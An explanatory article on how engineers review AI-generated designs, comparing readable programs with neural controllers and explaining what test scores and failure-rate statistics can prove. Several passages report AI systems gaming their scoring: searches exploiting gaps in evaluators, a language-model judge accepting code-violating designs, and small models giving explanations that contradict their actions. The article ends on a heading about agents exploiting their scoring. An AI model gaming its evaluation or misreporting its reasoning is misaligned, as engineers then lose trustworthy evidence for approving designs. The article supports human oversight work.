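# Human review of AI-generated engineering designs: when being able to inspect a design matters more than its performance score

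## What an engineer is asked to approve when AI proposes a design

Engineers have long used computers to analyse designs. AI systems now produce designs too, such as the program that runs a boiler, the arrangement of concrete walls in a tower, or the calculation that sizes a foundation. Most of these systems use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and write text and computer code in reply to instructions. Before a company builds or switches on what such a system proposes, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. In safety-critical work, that person is normally a qualified engineer.

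The engineer receives the artefact, which may be a program, a drawing, a circuit description, a calculation or a trained neural network. A person can read some of these line by line but can understand almost nothing of others, however well they perform in tests.

### What AI designs today

Many factories and treatment plants run on programmable logic controllers, which are rugged computers that read sensors and switch motors and valves. In 2026 Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes programs for these controllers inside Siemens's engineering software. An agent here is a language model that runs other software in a loop until it reaches a goal. The Eigen agent splits a task into steps, checks its output against the project's requirements, revises it and then hands it to an engineer for review. Siemens piloted the product with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. The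 company advertises that work is two to five times faster than by hand, but does not describe how it measured this.

Research prototypes start earlier in the design process, from a request in plain language. *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one agent turns the request into numerical limits, a second writes the controller's code and a third tunes its parameters in simulation. The paper's worked example is an industrial boiler.

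Chip designers also write their designs as text, in hardware description languages such as Verilog, which other software converts into a physical circuit. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, proposed removing unnecessary bits from the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, reports that TPU designers checked that the change was correct, and that standard design tools later in the process found the same saving independently. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a later circuit as counterintuitive but so efficient that it went directly into the next generation of TPUs, though he did not explain how engineers had checked it.

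In structural engineering, generative tools predate the current language models. *Generative AI-driven architectural and structural engineering designs* (Wang and Liao, 2026) reviews several families of models that learn from existing designs to place structural components and set their dimensions. In newer systems, a language model proposes designs and conventional structural software checks them. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose the sizes and materials of beams, trusses and frames. A finite-element program, which divides a structure into small pieces and computes the forces and movements in each, then listed every breach of the building code and how large it was, and the model revised the design. Over 44 test cases, compliance with the code rose from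 56.8% without this feedback to 98.6% with it.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, gave an AI model more freedom, letting it change the number of concrete cores and walls in a building, the plan of the cores and the system that resists wind and earthquakes. Block (2026), in *Can AI Co-Design Structures?*, presents an early prototype that focuses instead on turning a written request into a building model made of explicit elements, which an engineer can open and edit.

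Calculations are the least visible kind of artefact and probably the most common. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on one real structural analysis task at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet-engine components. The agent read the company's written procedure, wrote code to convert the incoming load data, and ran the same verified tools that the engineers use. The data differed from what the procedure described in format, units, naming and method. Any of these differences would have stopped a conventional script, but the agent handled all four correctly in all ten independent runs.

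Sometimes the proposed design is itself a trained neural network. Grid operators, for example, have to solve AC optimal power flow, the problem of setting generators at the lowest cost without exceeding the physical limits of the lines. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a neural network that proposes solutions, and the share of feasible solutions rose from 14% to over 88%. A network that controls equipment directly is called a neural policy. Numerical weights determine its behaviour, rather than rules that people can read.

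### The generate-and-score loop

In several of these systems, a language model writes candidates, a program scores them, the best stay in the pool for further revision, and a person sees the winner. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

An AlphaEvolve user must supply a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has markers around the parts that the system may change. It can be crude, but Google Cloud's customer guide, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, calls for code that already works. The evaluator is a program that takes a candidate and returns one or more scores, where higher is better by convention. The user can also add background material, such as equations or papers.

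In each cycle, AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model returns edits that replace passages of the earlier program. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the result and stores the new program with its score. A first test that needs little computation can eliminate weak programs before the more demanding tests. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. A search may use thousands of responses from the language models.

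One product of this loop helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processors stand idle wastes those processors, and the aim was to waste less. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The winning rule was

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

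and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when *c* equals *m*, so they favour machines whose free processors and memory match the proportions of the job. If the job would take half of each on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would take half the processors but only a tenth of the memory on another, the second machine scores −5.8 and loses.

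The evaluator in this case was a simulator of Google's data centres that replayed historical workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google deployed it on all its machines. By the time Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

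A benchmark score is the number a design receives on a fixed set of tests or simulated cases. AI systems receive benchmark scores too, and the two are easy to confuse. The 98.6% that Luo and colleagues report is a score for their system, so an engineer reviewing one particular beam still has to find out whether it is among the other 1.4%.

A specification states precisely what a design must always or never do, so that someone can check the design against it, whereas a score ranks designs. Wang and colleagues describe a customer who asks for a controller that will "avoid overshoot". Their system turns this into the condition that the output *y* must never exceed its target *y*<sub>ref</sub> by more than a fraction σ of that target, or *y*(*t*) ≤ *y*<sub>ref</sub>(1 + σ) at every time *t*. With a target of 200 °C and σ at 5%, the temperature may never pass 210 °C. Since an AI agent wrote the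 condition as well as the controller, the engineer has to ask whether 5% is what the customer meant.

Building codes provide ready-made specifications that an evaluator can enforce. Jiang and colleagues use a physics engine, a program that computes how a building responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes. For each upper limit in the code, it calculates a margin, (limit − demand) / limit, with the sign reversed where the code sets a minimum. It accepts a design only if the smallest margin is zero or more. The language model proposes changes but does not decide which designs are accepted. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model make that decision instead and changed nothing else, 58.43% of the accepted designs violated the code. Both judges were automatic, so the comparison doesn't show how well an engineer would have done.

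Designs that the engine approved could still fail other checks. With one of the four language models in the experiment, 91% of the answers passed the checks inside the loop, but only 36% also passed a rule on beam proportions and tests under simulated earthquakes and winds that were not used in the search. Part of the drop occurred because the main version of the system did not enforce the beam rule during the search.

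People therefore shape the result well before they see it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover the unstated constraints and rewards that would steer the system to valid solutions. An engineer reviewing the selected design also has reason to examine the evaluator that selected it.

### Design review and operational supervision

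Engineering firms had ways of approving designs long before AI. In the usual sequence, often called do, check, approve, one engineer prepares a drawing or calculation, a second checks it for errors, and someone with the authority to release it signs it. For structures whose failure would endanger many people, a client or regulator may also require an independent check, in which engineers from outside the design team work from the same requirements, preferably with their own model, and compare answers. Luo and colleagues test their analysis program in a similar way, against models built separately in a commercial package. The models are separate because an error shared by both sides would not show up as a difference. In many countries the final signature must come from a licensed engineer, the engineer of record, who is professionally responsible for the design.

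Design review is the examination of a proposed design before anyone builds or deploys it. Yared Bekele, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, argues that an engineer reviewing a calculation must be able to trace each formula to a published source, reproduce the result and defend the choice of method to other professionals. Bekele's system, described in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* (2026), therefore has the language model select the method and leaves the arithmetic to a separate program, which reads its formulas from files that any engineer can open. For a strip foundation, the results matched the European Commission's worked examples for Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground engineering.

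Guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers, the profession's body in Britain, also advises engineers to tell a language model which responsibilities remain human. Its reason is that these models cannot yet calculate reliably. Bekele's reason will probably last longer, because models keep getting better at arithmetic, but a correct answer with no traceable source would still be hard to defend in a review.

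Reviewing a design is a different job from supervising a running system. A power plant operator watches instruments, responds to alarms and may have seconds to act. A design reviewer has hours or weeks, can ask questions and can send the work back, but has to think of dangerous situations that have not happened yet. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both jobs, but here it means only that a design cannot take effect until a person has approved it.

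Language models have also begun to help operate engineered systems. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys their use in control systems and separates design-time uses, such as writing a controller's code, from supervisory ones. In supervisory use, the model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller reacts within milliseconds and an automatic filter blocks unsafe commands. No engineer could approve each adjustment in advance, but a design review can still cover the controller, the filter and the range of adjustments the model may make.

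At GKN Aerospace, engineers reviewed the AI agent's plan, watched it work and signed off the output. The system logged each step so that a checker could retrace it. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that an agent that takes over the dull tasks may leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from software

Programmers review each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that reviewers accept, send back or reject. Platforms such as GitHub record who proposed the change, what the reviewers wrote, how long they took and whether somebody later undid the change. Much of this record is public, and AI agents now open pull requests too, so researchers can compare thousands of decisions about human and AI work in the same format.

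Nothing similar exists for bridges or substations. Engineering firms keep their check records private, every project differs from the last, and a fault may take decades to appear, if it ever does. The stakes also differ because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a building's owner cannot undo a fault and generate a replacement within seconds the way a programmer can.

Findings from software apply best to designs that are themselves code, such as controller programs and Verilog. Reviewers read these much as programmers read other code, although they also need to know the plant or the chip. The findings apply less well to structural layouts and foundation calculations, because reviewers of those designs trace loads down through a building and rely on codes of practice that have no close counterpart in most software.

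### A readable design or a better score

*Culture Clashes*, a study of language models in safety-critical engineering, sorts their uses by how independently the model acts, how much harm an error could do and how observable the artefact is. Observability is partly a matter of choice, because either a readable program or a neural network can often do the same job. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent searches for explicit control programs, where earlier work would have tuned the weights of a neural policy. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) take the same approach for a steel-rolling mill in *From Language Models to Control Policies*.

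The choice is easy when the readable design also performs best. Google chose a scheduling rule that outperformed a neural alternative and was also easier to interpret and debug. The choice is harder when a plant owner must decide between a controller written as a page of rules, which an engineer can follow from sensor reading to valve position, and a neural controller that no one can follow but that scores several points higher in the simulator. Choosing the rules means accepting a known loss of performance for the chance that an engineer who reads them will find a dangerous fault the simulator missed.

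## What makes a design inspectable

A design is inspectable if a qualified reader can work out, in the time available, how it will behave in the cases that matter. Inspectability therefore depends on the reader, the question being asked and the time available as well as on the design, and changing any of these can change whether the design is inspectable.

Google's rule for assigning computing jobs to machines is a convenient example because it fits on one line. One of its four terms divides a job's share of a machine's free memory by its share of the free processor capacity. A programmer reading the rule can see within a minute, without running a simulator, that a job requesting no processor capacity would mean dividing by zero, which is a possible problem to look into. To find out whether the rule could send a job to a machine with too little memory, the programmer would also have to read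 the rest of the scheduler, which determines which machines the rule considers. A manager who can't follow the algebra couldn't investigate either question.

### Interpretability, explanation and verification

Machine-learning researchers usually treat interpretability as a property of the model or program alone. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two measures of it: the number of lines of code and the cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent routes through a program. A computer can calculate both without a human reader. A short program is usually easier to follow than a long one, but an engineer who could follow 300 lines with sensible names may be unable to follow 30 lines full of unexplained constants. Measuring how much reviewers understand therefore requires experiments with people.

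An after-the-fact explanation is one that a system, or a separate tool, produces after a decision is made. It typically covers a single decision and may not match the computation that led to it.

A design is formally verifiable if a computer can prove that it meets a specification, even if nobody understands the design. For example, verification tools can prove narrow limits on the outputs of some small neural networks that no one can read. Conversely, an engineer may easily follow a program whose properties cannot currently be proved because it controls a physical process too complicated to describe exactly.

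### What a reader can learn from each kind of controller

Controllers can be roughly ranked by how much a reader can establish about situations nobody has tested, and neural policies rank lowest. Guo and colleagues trained one for LunarLander, a standard exercise in which a controller must land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward. The resulting policy had about 10,000 weights. With access to every weight, an engineer could calculate by hand which engine fires at a given height, speed and tilt. But that calculation covers only one situation, and the weights offer no practical way to find out where the behaviour changes. The engineer can learn what inputs the network receives, which commands it can give and what reward it was trained on, but has to run it to learn the rest.

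Some neural controllers also produce a written reason for each action. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models control the temperature of a 50 × 50 × 60 cm box. At each 60-second step, the model received the target temperature and the temperatures inside and outside the box, and returned a heater setting, an on or off command for the fan, and an explanation. The most accurate model, Qwen-3 14B, had an average error of 0.086 °C. The smallest models sometimes wrote that the fan would heat the box, or that the temperature needed no correction, and then switched the fan on anyway.

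An engineer can catch the mistake about the fan from the equation that Østensen and colleagues use for the box:

d*T*/d*t* = *H*/(ρ*VC*<sub>p</sub>) − *F*(*T* − *T*<sub>amb</sub>)/*V*

Here *T* is the temperature inside the box, *T*<sub>amb</sub> the temperature outside, *H* the heater's power, *F* the airflow from the fan, *V* the volume of the box, and ρ and *C*<sub>p</sub> the density and heat capacity of air. When the box is warmer than its surroundings, the last term lowers the temperature, and a stronger airflow lowers it faster.

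A bad explanation is a good reason to distrust a controller, but a sensible one is weaker evidence that the controller can be trusted. The two largest models' explanations always matched their actions, and current models are far stronger than any of the five, but Østensen and colleagues acknowledge that such text may not reflect the process behind the action. *EvoSignal* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs for traffic lights, raises the same objection to language models that run the lights directly. The explanations are also produced as the controller acts, so a reviewer who must decide before it is in service can read only those from test runs.

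When a design is a readable program, a reviewer can read its rules directly. Guo and colleagues also had a language model write and revise LunarLander controllers as ordinary code, and the best one was 59 lines long. The simplified version in their paper divides the descent into three bands of altitude. In the top band, above 0.6 in the simulator's units, the program fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, and otherwise corrects its tilt. In the middle band it also corrects sideways drift. In the lowest band, at 0.2 and below, it brakes and adjusts the position but has no rule for tilt. A reader can spot that gap in a few minutes. The full program has extra rules for rotation speed and for when the legs touch the ground, so a reviewer would check those next and then try a slow, tilted descent in the simulator. Reviewers can read the steel-mill controllers of Siboni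 and colleagues in the same way.

A reader can find out what a program does from its code, but without a specification may have to guess what it should do. In *EvoSignal*, a copy of the program runs at each junction and chooses among four phases, which are groups of traffic movements that can have a green light together without conflict. Every 30 seconds, it gives each phase a priority, and the phase with the highest priority gets the green light. A specification might require that conflicting traffic never has a green light at the same time. A reader can confirm this from the list of phases, whatever the priorities are, because the program can only choose a phase on that list.

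A requirement that no driver waits more than five minutes would take more work to check. Both programs analysed in the paper give a phase a bonus for having gone without a green light, but one caps the bonus. A reader checking for the five-minute rule would suspect that the cap could let a single car on a side street lose to a busy main road repeatedly. Without the rule, that reader might approve of the cap because it keeps most of the traffic moving. In a stress test with 24,000 vehicles in an hour on the Jinan network, the average wait was 333 seconds for two programs from the search that produced the cap, and 197 seconds for three from the other search. This is consistent with the suspicion but does not confirm it, because the programs differ in several other ways.

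A machine-checked proof is a formal argument in which a program has tested every step. If such a proof showed that no wait exceeds five minutes, a reviewer would no longer need to trace the bonus through the code. They would instead read the requirement and the proof's assumptions, which might include that every vehicle detector works. Guo and colleagues describe their lander program as suitable for formal verification, though they did not attempt a proof.

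This order is only a rule of thumb. A proof that a neural policy never exceeds a pressure limit is better evidence about that limit than an hour spent reading a program. But the proof doesn't help with dangers the specification left out, which an engineer is more likely to notice with a readable program.

### Hard cases

A program can be too long to review in full even when every line is clear. Suppose a reviewer can check 200 lines of controller code an hour. The lander program would take less than 20 minutes, but a program of 500,000 lines would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The longer program may still be inspectable for a narrow question. To find out what can open a particular relief valve, for example, a reviewer can search for every command to that valve and read those passages.

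Dividing a program into parts with fixed inputs and outputs also makes it easier to inspect. The traffic programs in *EvoSignal* have separate functions for summarising the traffic, scoring the phases and adjusting for conditions elsewhere in the network. In this experiment, the structure did not reduce performance. When the researchers removed it and let the language model write one continuous block, the best program scored 0.3977, the same to four decimal places as the best structured program, and the average over three runs was slightly lower.

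A very short program can be almost impossible to inspect. For example, a five-line program might read a boiler's sensors, pass the readings to a neural network, limit the network's output to between 0 and 80%, and send the result to a valve. An engineer can see at once that the program will never command the valve to open beyond 80%, but can't tell when it will open, because that depends on the network. An engineer who approves the program is therefore also approving the network.

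AlphaEvolve's work on power grids raises a similar problem, because its readable code was a means of improving a graph neural network, a type of network that suits data about connected things such as power stations and lines. A grid engineer could read every change that AlphaEvolve made to the code and still not know what solution the trained network would produce on a winter evening with one line out of service. Reviewers have to approve the network itself, and the rise in feasible solutions that Novikov and colleagues report, from 14% to over 88%, did not make it easier to inspect.

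The engineer could, however, check each proposal by putting its generator settings into the equations for the grid. A matrix-multiplication method that AlphaEvolve helped to find in 2025 is even easier to check. AlphaEvolve designed parts of an optimisation procedure, which found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Anyone with enough patience can work through these and confirm that the answer is always right, without having to trust the procedure. Each grid proposal needs its own check, so checking has to continue for as long as the network is in use. The design review therefore has to treat checking as part of operation, and cover the checker and what happens when it rejects a proposal.

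A design can be completely visible but not inspectable, as with some AI-designed radio-frequency chips. In work published in *Nature Communications*, a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University used deep learning to design wireless chips, including the shapes of metal that guide and filter the signals. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The group has since built millimetre-wave circuits from AI-generated layouts, and the trade magazine Electronics For You reports that these circuits matched and sometimes beat the work of experienced engineers.

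An engineer can measure every piece of metal in such a layout and check that no two pieces are closer together than the factory allows. But they can't work out from the drawing how the chip will treat a signal at a frequency outside the test range. They need a simulation or a measurement for that, much as they would with a neural policy. A surprising design can still be inspectable. For example, the TPU circuit that Jeff Dean called counterintuitive may well be one that a chip designer can trace from input to output.

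### Google's case for readable code

Google could have used either its one-line scheduling rule or a neural policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, and it chose the rule. After deployment, the rule saved a measured 0.7% of computing resources, which matched the simulator's results.

Novikov and colleagues list four operational advantages of human-readable code: interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. These are plausible for a formula with four terms. If a machine receives an odd job, an engineer can put two numbers into the formula and see why. If Google starts buying machines with more memory, the engineer can work out in advance which way the scores will move. But Google published no score for the neural alternative and no record of faults found by reading the formula, so the list reflects experienced engineers' judgement rather than measurement.

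The risk was also small because the rule only ranks machines that Borg, Google's scheduling software, has already found able to run the job. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine that lacks the memory for it. The same limit would have applied to a neural policy. Google's preference for code therefore rested more on everyday maintenance than on preventing accidents, and because the rule also performed better, Google didn't have to give up performance to get code it could inspect.

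### What readability costs in performance

Other designers do have to give up some performance to get a design they can inspect. Sengupta says the strange radio-chip layouts reach performance that was previously unachievable, so a company that accepted only layouts its engineers understood would lose some of it. Most direct numerical comparisons come from work on controllers.

In the LunarLander experiment, Guo and colleagues gave both methods about a million steps in the simulator. The neural policy earned an average reward of 214, and the 59-line program earned 144. But the program landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the network, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it may suit tasks where success is all or nothing.

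That conclusion is shaky. Guo and colleagues scored each controller on ten landings during the search, and if the success rates also come from ten, the difference is a single landing. Success also means a reward of at least 200, which is not quite the same as landing safely. If 70% of the program's attempts earned 200 or more and the overall average was 144, the remaining attempts averaged about 12 at most. The network averaged 214, so many of its failures could have scored just below 200. Guo and colleagues note that the evolved programs tend either to succeed decisively or to fail completely. For equipment that can hurt people, a controller with fewer but much worse failures may be a poor choice. The network also used default training settings, so a specialist could perhaps have improved it.

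The traffic results are better evidence and closer to infrastructure. *EvoSignal* tests its programs on simulated versions of two real road networks, with 12 signalled junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, under five patterns of observed traffic. A language model wrote and revised the programs in advance, and they run without one. *EvoSignal* compares them with 12 other controllers, six of which are neural policies trained by reinforcement learning.

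The researchers ran separate searches with different priorities. The default program balanced travel time, queues and waiting time. It cut waiting time by 16.8% to 49.2% relative to the best of the 12 in each traffic pattern, but its journeys were usually a little slower than under the best neural policy. A second program came from a search that put nearly all the weight on travel time and queues. The table compares that program with the best of the six neural policies on each measure. Negative numbers mean the readable program did better.

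| Traffic pattern | Travel time | Queue length | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | −1.0% | −3.3% | −3.3% |
| Jinan 2 | −0.5% | −2.0% | −3.4% |
| Jinan 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Hangzhou 1 | +1.1% | +7.0% | +4.6% |
| Hangzhou 2 | +0.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |

In Jinan, the readable program performed no worse than the neural policies. The search used the Jinan 1 traffic, which gives the program an advantage in that row, but the researchers did not adjust the program for the other four. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The figures for the neural policies are averages from an earlier published benchmark, whereas the researchers chose the best program from its search and ran it once on each traffic pattern. All the tests ran in a simulator, so they don't show how either kind of controller would handle a broken detector or a closed road.

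Readable controllers used to lag further behind neural policies. Max-pressure control is an established, human-written rule that gives the green light to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. Journeys under this rule took 2.5% longer than under the best neural policy in Jinan 1 and 6.9% longer in Hangzhou 1. The language model's programs eliminated the gap in Jinan 1 and most of the gap in Hangzhou 1.

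Hangzhou 1 is the one traffic pattern where a neural policy kept a clear lead. Even a readable program found by searching on that network's own traffic produced journeys about 1% longer and queues about 5% longer than the leading policy, Advanced-CoLight. That would add roughly three seconds to a five-minute trip and two or three queueing cars across the 16 junctions. However, the average wait under the program was about ten seconds shorter.

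## What a benchmark score proves and what it leaves out

The case for giving up a readable design to gain a few points in a simulator depends on how well those points predict what the design will do in service. Simulator scores can predict everyday performance quite well. For example, a few hundred simulated ordinary days will show roughly how often a controller keeps a boiler within two degrees of its target. Rare and dangerous failures are harder to measure, because a test set can easily contain none of the situations that cause them.

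### Scores for AI systems and scores for designs

A company can use public benchmark scores to choose between two AI systems or to estimate how many bad designs to expect. Luo and colleagues measured 98.6% compliance with the building code. At that rate, an office that runs 1,000 similar jobs should expect about 14 structures that breach the code, and perhaps more if its jobs are harder than the benchmark's.

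Even a perfect record supports only a modest claim about the next design. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its trials. For an observer with no other information, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, an AI system that has produced 20 acceptable designs in a row has a one in 22 chance of getting the next one wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no good way to measure how similar software projects are.

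A design's own score is direct evidence of its average performance in cases like the ones simulated. It supports a claim about safety only if the simulator can reproduce the dangerous situations and runs enough cases for a rare failure to show up.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a controller fails in an unknown share *p* of the situations it will meet, and an engineer tests it on *n* situations drawn independently from the same range. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean run, the engineer can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run very unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so

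*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 42 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%. A controller that fails in one situation out of 15 would pass all 42 more than 5% of the time, so the engineer can't rule it out with 95% confidence.

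To show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 situations, the engineer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer could run them in three and a half days. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, and the same claim needs about 47,000 tests. If the engineer repairs the fault instead, the count starts again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that passed them. An AI agent that revises a controller every few minutes therefore never builds up a long test record for any one version.

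The strictest safety targets are far beyond what testing can demonstrate. In civil aviation, the best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this target would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating the target by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. For industrial plants, the top level of the international standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than 10<sup>−8</sup> dangerous failures per hour from equipment that works continuously, which would still take about 34,000 years to demonstrate.

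In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot practically show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. For a target failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They also examined a method meant to require less testing, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and predict reliability from the improvement so far. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

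Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that make decisions rarely but compute them quickly. If a program makes one decision a day, and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to about 16 months. In infrastructure, a program that sets a reservoir's releases every morning might qualify. But Butler and Finelli warn that systems making infrequent decisions usually need more computation for each one, and that testers also have to establish whether each answer was right.

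### Adding other evidence to the tests

The 3/*n* calculation uses only test results, but an engineer usually knows more about the design. Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account. The engineer states how likely various failure rates seemed before the tests, and the results then raise or lower those probabilities.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure should give it a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, but only a 9% chance of surviving the next ten thousand. An engineer who wants very high confidence after a test of feasible length must have most of that confidence before the test begins.

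Later researchers asked how engineers could justify that initial confidence. Self-driving cars made the problem pressing, because nobody can drive enough miles to prove a very low accident rate. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) propose a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which assessors state only the beliefs they have evidence for and calculate with the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the initial confidence on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and raising it if the car also completes its simulated driving without a failure.

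Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive general formulas for the worst case. A simple case shows how much difference prior evidence can make. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a controller has no dangerous faults, and know nothing about how often it would fail if it did have one. After *k* clean runs, the probability of *m* more is at least the smallest value of

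[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)<sup>*k*+*m*</sup>] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

where *x* is the failure rate of a faulty controller, set as unfavourably as possible. After 1,000 clean runs, this gives at least a 97% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 93% chance of surviving the next 10,000.

Most of that 93% comes from the 90% the assessors started with, so they need good grounds for the starting figure. Salako and Muhammad mention successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. A reviewer who has traced every rule in a short controller has some grounds of this kind. Nobody can trace a neural policy rule by rule, so its assessors would need a proof or a long service record.

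The tests also have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a program may pass a long series of tests because they were all easy, and that assessors need further evidence to rule this out. For example, an engineer learns little about how a power grid would perform in a heatwave from 30,000 simulations that all start from one mild winter day, with small random changes. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly change the result.

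In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made long simulated tests much easier since 1993. But they say the main doubt is then about the test software, including the part that decides whether an answer is correct. They also reject a single numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

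Many designs don't need extreme reliability. Bishop makes this point about software in general in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* A boiler, for instance, has a relief valve as well as a controller. If the controller lets the pressure rise too far once in 10,000 starts, and the valve independently fails to open once in 1,000 such events, the boiler is in danger once in 10 million starts. Engineers could test a controller to the 1-in-10,000 standard in a few days, provided the simulator is realistic.

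### Choosing the winner inflates its score

All these calculations assume that somebody chose the design before testing it. An automated search tests many designs and keeps the one with the best result, so luck in the tests partly determines which design an engineer sees.

Suppose 100 controllers are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus normally distributed random noise. On average, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. With 1,000 controllers, the excess is about 3.2 standard deviations.

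The effect can be large when tests are few. If 100 lander programs each succeed 60% of the time and each gets ten landings, the number Guo and colleagues used during their search, the best of the 100 is almost certain to succeed nine or ten times. On new landings, it would succeed about six times in ten. With 1,000 landings each, the noise in each success rate would be a tenth as large. Real candidates also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine.

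Selection can also invalidate the bound on the failure rate. Suppose a search produces 1,000 controllers, each of which fails in 10% of situations, though not in the same ones. About 12 will pass 42 tests by luck. An engineer who receives one of the 12 and applies the formula will conclude that its failure rate is below 7%. Systems such as AlphaEvolve add to the problem because the language model revises designs using earlier scores and can gradually fit them to the peculiarities of the test cases.

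The remedy is to keep some cases out of the search and test the chosen design on them afterwards, as Novikov and colleagues did with Google's scheduling rule. Those cases work properly as a test only once. If a team revises the design after seeing the result and retests it on the same cases, they have become part of the search.

### What the evaluator omits

Fresh cases from the same simulator don't help if the simulator leaves out something important. Thirty thousand runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate inside the simulator, but the real rate may be much higher. Evaluators tend to omit whatever is hard to model or easy to forget, such as drifting sensors or the space that a maintenance crew needs. A mild example is the beam rule that Jiang and colleagues did not enforce during their search.

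A search can also make an omission in the score worse. Suppose an evaluator scores a boiler controller only on how closely the temperature follows its target. The simulator has no penalty for wear on the fuel valve, so the search may select a controller that moves the valve thousands of times a day, and higher-scoring controllers may break it sooner. An engineer who knows valves could spot this from the code or from a plot of the valve's position, but not from the score. In Siboni and colleagues' work, a steel-mill controller scored best and then stalled.

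Operating conditions change too. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers have no general way to convert it for another. A traffic controller tested on last year's journeys may have to handle traffic from a new housing estate this year. The controller may also change traffic patterns itself, if drivers learn which roads now have shorter waits and switch to them, and a simulator that replays recorded journeys can't reproduce that change.

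### Agents that exploit their scoring

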